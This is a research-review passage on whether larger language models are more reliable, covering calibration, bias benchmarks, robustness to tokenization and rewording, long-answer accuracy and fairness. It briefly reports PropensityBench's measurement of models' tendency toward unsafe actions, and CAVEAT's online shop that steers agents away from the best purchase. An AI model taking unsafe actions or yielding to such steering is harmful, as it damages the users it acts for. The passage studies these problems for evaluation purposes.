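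Whether more capable models appear more reliable can depend on the measure. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on general knowledge questions, while calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. In Wang, Han and colleagues' study, models with more general knowledge were better at judging whether agents' actions were safe when the score counted both safe and unsafe actions (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better when it counted only the safe ones (0.16).

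The bias benchmark BBQ has the same problem, since a higher score may reflect better reasoning and show little about bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

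Correlations across models can't show that scale caused an improvement, because developers also change the data and safety training from one model to the next. Comparisons within a model family reduce this problem but don't remove it.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in an online shop that steers them away from the best purchase, and it reports some of the clearest recent gains. With little reasoning, the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol, from smallest to largest, made the best purchase 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time. Sol reached 90.0% with more reasoning. Larger size had not helped the older GPT-5 models, which scored 0% at all three sizes. The newer models still did worse with the steering than on the same decisions without it.

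A larger model can also be more robust without being more accurate. Language models normally split words into standard pieces, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests them on unusual splits. On mathematics problems in several languages, the unusual splits reduced accuracy by 21.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16.2% for one with 14 billion. With normal splits, accuracy was nearly the same at every size.

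Rewording a question can still make a strong model get it wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares how many questions a model gets right in at least one wording with how many it gets right in every wording. The difference was smaller for stronger models but didn't disappear. Rabanser and colleagues studied agents and found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but often less consistent.

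Long answers are another possible exception. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate at the start of an answer, but their accuracy fell faster as the answer went on. The decline grew by up to 39 times with scale, though this ratio overstates the problem because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. On one test, only 8.7% of the claims by a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model were supported.

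Some errors come from the task itself. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that missing context and ambiguity limit how reliable any model can be. If a traveller asks for "the morning flight" and there are two, using a larger model won't reveal which one the traveller means. A clarifying question could, so the limit on a first answer need not apply to a whole conversation.

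Causal reasoning has improved a great deal, as the high scores of recent reasoning models on CLadder show. Progress on avoiding shortcuts is more mixed. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but recent vision-language models still often give the usual number of legs when a picture shows an extra one.

There is less evidence that scale improves fairness. *HALF* (2025) tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and grouped tasks by how much harm unfairness could do. In medicine, law and other high-risk uses, fairness scores stayed between 45.5% and 46.8%. In low-risk uses, they rose from 41.0% to 55.0%. In medium-risk uses, they rose from 37.7% to 46.3%, then fell to 26.7% for the largest model, mainly because of poor results on recommendations and translation. All three models are small, and a different choice of tasks could have produced a different trend.

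*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards unsafe actions, found a similarly weak correlation, about 0.10, between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

Greater capability may help less with fairness partly because many decisions have no correct answer. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes about applicants' qualifications. But when two applicants are equally qualified, it can still favor the one from a particular group, and an accuracy test would not detect this.
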